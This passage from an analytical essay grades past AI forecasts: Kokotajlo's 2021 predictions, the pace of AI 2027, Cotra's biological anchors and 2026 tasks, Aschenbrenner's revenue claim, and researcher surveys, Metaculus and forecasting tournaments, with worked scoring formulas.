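Spicer gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but the rows add up to 9 and 7. The rows also imply a mean correctness of $(2\times19+9)/35=1.34$ out of 2, not the 1.43 that Spicer reports. Neither error changes the overall result much. Just over half the claims were fully right, and that share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

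Spicer compares these results with Arb's grades for Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for "smartness" (correctness times difficulty), against 1.43 and 3.37 for Kokotajlo. Spicer admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Asimov was looking an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo no more than about three. Different people also rated the difficulty of the two men's predictions. Dividing each smartness score by the matching correctness score gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned credit, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo therefore scored higher because he was right more often, though about things his grader considered easier. It would be more useful to compare him with other people who made forecasts in 2021 for the same years.

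Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, and Spicer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. Spicer also praised Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. As evidence, Spicer first cited a model that had used less than a tenth of that. A reader then pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

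Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the order in which the technology would develop. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason by writing what he called notes to themselves, and then to work in "bureaucracies" of several AIs that call on one another and check each other's work. Developers now call the notes chain of thought and the bureaucracies agent frameworks. He also expected AI companies to earn enough in 2023 to earn back their training costs within about a year, and AI assistants to take off in 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had just asked what the obvious next step was, and that he felt lucky to have gotten the exact years right.

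He was much less accurate about how society would respond. He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate internets. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, although he isn't sure how much hidden influence AI has had. He also predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He correctly forecast AI agents, but he thought companies would create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used maths, coding and web research problems instead.

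Spicer also had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society. This matters for *AI 2027*, whose later chapters depend heavily on what governments and companies do. Collier suggested that Kokotajlo might also underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo agreed about the chip factories but rejected the general criticism, pointing out that he had predicted no self-driving cars and no AI-driven jump in economic growth by 2026.

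Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her believe *AI 2027*, and he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The newer scenario covers fewer years, which should make it easier to get right. But it also involves more technological steps, including AIs that keep learning after training, entirely new designs, and an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly improves itself. His earlier success is good evidence that he can predict the next step or two, but weaker evidence that he can predict a long chain of steps, because each one adds another chance to go wrong.

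### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work at a leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors included many dated numbers, so graders can estimate how fast the real world is moving through the story. This is the pace multiplier:

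$$m=\frac{\text{months the scenario takes to reach a given level}}{\text{months the real world takes to reach it}}$$

A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule. If the scenario reaches a benchmark score after five months and real AI reaches it after six, the multiplier is 5/6, or 0.83.

In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that two benchmark scores forecast for August had very nearly been reached by the end of September, and described the delay as weeks rather than months. That is true, but the scenario was only a few months old, so even a short delay meant noticeably slower progress than forecast. If "August" means the end of the month, progress ran at about 0.83 times the forecast pace. If it means the beginning, the forecast was for four months ahead and the figure is 0.67. Commenters argued that a slowdown of this size would matter a great deal over several years.

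They also disagreed about which scores to count. The scenario predicted that coding agents would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The AI Futures Project graded the forecast using a best score of 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which meant that about a fifth of the predicted gain had occurred. The October post used a score of 80% for the same model, or about three-fifths of the gain. The higher figure comes from letting a model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. One commenter objected that this can cost more than paying a person to do the work.

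In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall multiplier at roughly 0.65. Averaging results within categories such as compute and revenue, then combining the categories, gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These figures were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly growing on schedule. The project preferred to weight by category because it considers compute less informative than what AI can do. This seems reasonable, and the project can't have chosen this weighting to flatter itself, since it produced a lower score.

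Other results depended on which version of a forecast they graded. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. On that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory they published. The figures differ because the published graph contained an error. The lower figure is the right one for grading what readers saw in 2025, though the higher one might be better for judging the underlying model.

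The worst score, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. An author of the scenario explained in a comment on Second Thoughts (2026) that the score was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was helping when the story began. As a made-up example, suppose the scenario had research speeding up from 1.10 to 1.30 times its normal rate, and the authors later decide that it went from 1.00 to 1.12. AI achieved only 10% of the expected gain measured from the original starting point, but 60% measured from the corrected one. The forecast was wrong either way, but with the corrected starting point, most of the error comes from misjudging how much AI was already helping.

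The authors graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found that progress was at 70–90% of its pace. It would be easy to conclude that AI had sped up since February. If the average was 0.65 over the roughly nine months to the end of 2025 and 0.80 over the sixteen months to August, then the multiplier for the seven months in between would be

$$\frac{16\times0.80-9\times0.65}{7}\approx0.99$$

In other words, AI would have been progressing at almost exactly the speed the scenario described. But the authors had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They had begun estimating uplift separately for public and internal AI systems instead of using one number for both. Some of these changes probably raised the score, though removing compute predictions that were on schedule may have lowered it. The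 February and August ranges also overlap. Measuring how much AI progress sped up would require grading the same predictions by the same method at both dates.

A multiplier below 1 also doesn't show that the authors expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland explained in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts, though close to the year most of them considered the single most likely. His own median for an AI that could outperform human coders was 2030. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved that estimate to mid-2028. This is still earlier than either median, so the same evidence could suggest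 that their own forecasts were too late.

There is a general reason why scenarios like this tend to run fast. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five. A writer who always picks the most likely duration will finish the story in 20 months. On average, though, the steps will take

$$10\,(0.6\times2+0.4\times5)=32\text{ months}$$

for a multiplier of about 0.63, even though the writer was right about the odds at every step. The chance that all ten steps take two months is only 0.6%. Commenters raised a version of this problem. Lifland replied that the authors had also tried to keep the whole story plausible, so the effect may be smaller for *AI 2027*, but it does mean that 1 is a harsh standard for such a scenario.

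The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use. Some of these predictions deserve little credit. AI companies, for example, already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out, as the authors acknowledge. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most. In August they judged the scenario's account of coding in early 2026 very accurate, but saw no sign of the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, which happens in the scenario by mid-2026. This looks like Kokotajlo's earlier pattern of doing better on technology than on politics. The authors published their numbers and admitted their mistakes, but they also chose what to measure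 and how to grade it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made her most influential forecast in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match people, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much, which depended on how quickly spending on AI, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms would grow. Multiplying the growth in all three gives the growth in *effective compute*. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

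In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared these inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. The report card covers Tom Davidson's later version of the model, but most of its findings also apply to Cotra's. Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, which was impressive given the unusual boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. Most of the rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, including a failure to allow for longer training runs.

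Errors in growth rates compound quickly. Alexander describes the model as dealing with a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Closing a gap that size would take

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx22\text{ years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx12\text{ years}$$

This calculation is rough because the full model lets growth rates change, but it shows how one bad input can move the forecast by a decade. When Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

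Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match an old image classifier halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress on a broader task would be slower. Later research found much faster progress at the frontier than on easy tasks like this one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this as a weakness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs like algorithmic progress.

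The review suggests that Cotra forecast hardware and spending well and algorithms poorly, and that she was too confident in the combined result. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Nobody can score the 2050s date itself yet, and when Alexander calls it twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. Better inputs make 2030 a better estimate than the original, but the model could still be wrong about how much computation human-level AI requires.

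### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Cotra's more recent forecasts are much easier to check. In January 2026, for each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

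| Area | Task given 80% | Verdict | Task given 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
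| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Unclear, but met "in spirit" |

Several of these verdicts needed judgement. Fable rated it likely that AI had organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol did not. Fable also counted the four-minute video as done at first, but the best examples the models found were simple scenes such as fish swimming. For the visual novel, both models cited games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had done more than write one paragraph for most of them, but thought a well-equipped AI agent could probably meet her standard. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics,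 but readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper by itself.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the tally alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about 3.7 by August 13 if the daily chance of AI achieving each task stayed constant. The count by then was four if we include the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which is close to her forecast, and only two without those generous verdicts. The unmet tasks still had more than four months left.

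Her estimate makes more sense as a judgement about how easily AI passed some of the tests, especially in mathematics. She also had evidence from outside the list. In March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Even so, she didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for much larger events, such as an intelligence explosion. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

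Both of Cotra's records suggest that she underestimates AI progress, but her 2020 error was far larger and concerned a different quantity. Someone who shortened all her forecasts by the same factor would assume she had learned nothing from the first mistake, but by 2022 she had already moved her median for human-level AI to 2040.

### Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he wrote after leaving OpenAI, argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and to bring big tech companies more than $100 billion a year by about the same time. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) judged the claim about graduates absolutely right for homework and exams, but ambiguous beyond that. Whether the revenue forecast was right depends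 on whose revenue it covers. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), drafted with substantial help from Claude, marked it as well behind schedule, citing annual rates of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic that spring. By late August, You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion, and cited an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. The forecast was therefore wrong if it meant one company earning $100 billion by mid-2026, and right by a wide margin if it meant the industry. If it meant the two leading companies together, they reached the mark at about the deadline. These figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, and Anthropic's is somewhat inflated because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers.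 Aschenbrenner's forecast about AI researchers does not come due until the end of 2027.

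## What graded surveys, tournaments and crowds show

Kokotajlo is well known partly because his early forecasts came true, so we can't use his record to judge AI forecasters in general. Surveys and tournaments are more useful for that because their organisers recruit people before anyone knows the outcomes. They also ask people the same questions, so a grader can compare one group with another.

### The researchers' milestones

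In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. For each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, they asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

Two people graded the answers in 2023, and both found them about right on average. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted six tasks that AI achieved before their median date and six that it achieved after that date or that were overdue, though his table seems to list eight late ones, three of them late by a year or less. Only one task fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

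Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, when the researchers had expected about 9, and gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score worsened to 0.27 when he made every predicted time 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he shortened them all by the same factor. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first.

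The researchers may not have known much, though. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). That person would have needed a good guess about the overall pace, but wouldn't have needed to know which tasks were easy. Levermore rounded most of the probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so the researchers' real score is probably a little better than 0.21.

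A median date is hard to score because it means only that the task is thought as likely to arrive before that year as after it. In 2016 the researchers' median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of theorems by this summer. The researchers had also put a 10% chance on this happening by 2026, so the miss is less serious than the forty-year gap suggests. With 32 tasks, even a perfectly calibrated panel should see about three arrive before their 10% dates.

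So we need to look at many medians together, and only at those whose dates have passed. Eleven of the 2016 medians fell in 2023 or earlier, and by Alexander's grades AI had done five of those tasks, which is as close to half as possible. Another fifteen medians were exactly ten years, so they fell in 2026. AI had already done six of those tasks by early 2023, and two more would make it more than half of the fifteen. Ten years was the median answer for tasks as different as running a 5-kilometre race and writing a Top 40 song, so it looks like a round number people give when they don't know.

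Feasibility is also hard to grade. Grace counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, but graders can see only what labs have done. Labs may not have tried very hard at Angry Birds, for example, so a lack of success there wouldn't show that the task was infeasible.

### Later surveys and moving dates

Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022 with 738 researchers, and the answers look much worse. Alexander found that nine tasks had come earlier than the median date and none had come on time or late. The lack of on-time or late tasks is uninformative, and is another case of early-resolution bias, because he checked in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024.

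The rest of his evidence is harder to dismiss. Eight of the nine tasks were achieved at a time the researchers had considered less than 10% likely. Some had been achieved before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five tasks the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

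Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the typical task moved three years later, about half the time that had passed. If he is right, the 2016 panel's success was partly luck, because people who always answer "six years" will look accurate if they happen to be asked six years before the event.

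We can't yet grade the surveys' dates for human-level AI, but we can check whether they are consistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the corresponding year for every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
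|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The columns describe almost the same event, yet their dates are always more than sixty years apart. Another change in wording also moved the date. In 2023, respondents who had to name a year for each probability put the "every task" date 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so most were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

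The dates have sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, in which the group's predicted date for human-level machines had moved from 2062 to 2076.

More recent panels still underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, so the jump may look bigger than it was.

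In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, this time with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Early-resolution bias is a risk here too, because nobody could show that these forecasts were too high until the end of the year. Still, the experts had expected a rise of 1.9 hours over eight months, and most of that rise happened in under three weeks.

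### Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from many users, and one version of its prediction gives more weight to users who have been accurate before. In 2023, people disputed whether its AI forecasts were any better than chance. One analysis had put their Brier score at 0.237, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only some of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the ordinary community forecast scored 0.207 and the weighted one 0.182.

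Metaculus also simulated the community's score on the assumption that every community probability was exactly right, and it was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good defence of the crowd's calibration, but it also means that the crowd was rarely confident enough to go far from 50%.

The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every yes-or-no question of the form "will the answer be $x$ or less?":

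$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^1\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{o\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability the community gave to an answer of at most $x$, $o$ is the true answer, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. $\mathbf 1\{o\le x\}$ is 1 when the true answer is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The community scored 0.096, while a flat forecast that treats all allowed answers as equally likely scored 0.172. The community's improvement on this baseline was 44%, compared with 17% for the yes-or-no questions. But anyone who looks up the current value can easily beat a flat forecast.

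*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. On a log score that gives zero to a flat forecast, the crowd averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat the flat one. Depending on the base of the logarithm, 0.701 means that the crowd typically put 1.6 to 2 times as much probability density on the true answer as a flat forecast would, and 2.17 means 4.5 to 9 times as much.

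The score depends on how wide a range the question-writer allows, because a flat forecast does worse on a wide range, so the score alone doesn't show that AI is that much harder to forecast than everything else. Prieto adds that the questions may have attracted less careful forecasting. Prieto also notes that an earlier AI tournament with top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766, although only 11 of its continuous questions had resolved.

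Prieto's most interesting test was for bias. For each question, he found how much of the crowd's probability lay at or below the true value:

$$u_i=F_i(o_i)$$

If the crowd was 90% sure that a benchmark score would be no higher than 80, and the score was 80, then $u_i=0.9$. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the crowd expected too little progress, and if they bunch near 0, it expected too much.

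Across all the questions, Prieto found no significant bias. With 69 questions, though, the test only detects a departure of at least about 16 percentage points from an even spread. It also lets opposite errors cancel out, and the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks while overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. The crowd's economic forecasts were slightly too high, but that could easily be chance.

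Prieto questions whether the results show that AI gets better at tests faster than it changes the world, and these doubts seem justified. Several of the compute questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The counts of papers covered periods of about six months and may mainly reflect conference deadlines.

Alexander looked instead at the site's forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The date on one popular question fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, then fell again in April 2022 when Google published a larger model. We can't score these dates, but they can't all have been good forecasts, and Alexander could find almost no reason for the rise.

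### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

AI results surprised both superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Across all topics, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

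Part of the explanation is that experts expected more technological progress in general than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong on AI but more wrong on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, so specialists may tend to be hopeful about their own field.

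Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were less accurate than the "nothing changes" and "the trend continues" baselines, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "nothing changes" baseline, but no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

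To see what combining forecasts can and can't fix, suppose each forecaster's error has a part $b$ that everyone shares and a random part with variance $s^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Averaging 100 forecasts removes almost all of the forecasters' random error but none of the error they share. Taking the median has much the same effect. If nearly everyone in 2022 underestimated language models, asking more people of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

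### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey about 2025 drew a rather different group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. According to the research group Epoch AI, half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

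| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
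| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The two later values are from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

This crowd's benchmark forecasts were much closer than those in the 2022 tournament. They beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench if that forecast starts from o3's score. Respondents could also give ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 81%. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

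The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. The overall forecast of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined early answers that were too low with later ones that were too high. Epoch AI puts the median forecast from before o3's announcement about 30 points below the final score, and the median of later answers about 10 points above it. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already passed the earlier median.

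The revenue forecast was the biggest miss, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly based on August data. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure could therefore explain roughly half of the miss, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating how fast sales would grow. The crowd overestimated how much public concern would grow, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

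Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored. It raised the other three ratings. The median forecasts for those increases were 60%, 65% and 30%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The 30% was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expertise.

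### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Most people who consult these records want to know whose forecasts of much later events to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the risks they gave for 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Epoch AI made a similar comparison on the 2025 benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 had an average score of 0.059 and those who expected it sooner had −0.014, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

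These results are good evidence against anyone who claims that the most accurate forecasters are clearly on their side. But they don't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. One reason is that 38 questions, several of which depend on the same events, give only a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If skill and long-range views have a true correlation $r$, and a fraction $R$ of the variation in people's scores reflects real skill, the correlation we should expect to see is

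$$r_{\text{seen}}=r\sqrt{R}$$

With $r=0.3$ and $R=0.25$, that comes to 0.15. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation of that size about half the time. In addition, most tournament participants were skilled forecasters or specialists, and an effect of skill is harder to find among people who all have a fair amount of it.

The 2025 comparison is more precise. The reported p-value implies that the true gap between the groups was probably at most about a quarter of a point, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. So the two groups forecast these benchmarks about equally well. What we can infer from that depends on how much their views about 2025 differed.

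The groups' forecasts often didn't differ much. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree on a crucial point, how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people like this could give identical forecasts for every test in the table, and then no result could favour either of them. The groups did disagree on FrontierMath, where the short-timeline group expected higher scores, but one benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the more accurate group understood the future better or guessed luckily.

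The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and they were also more worried about AI. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Using only the AI questions wouldn't be a better way to judge the two groups, because those questions mostly reflect one surprise about language models, and someone can foresee better test scores without knowing whether AI will be dangerous.

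A fairer test would use questions that the two sides disagree on now and that will resolve before it is too late to learn from them. The tournament has at least one, due to resolve in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.
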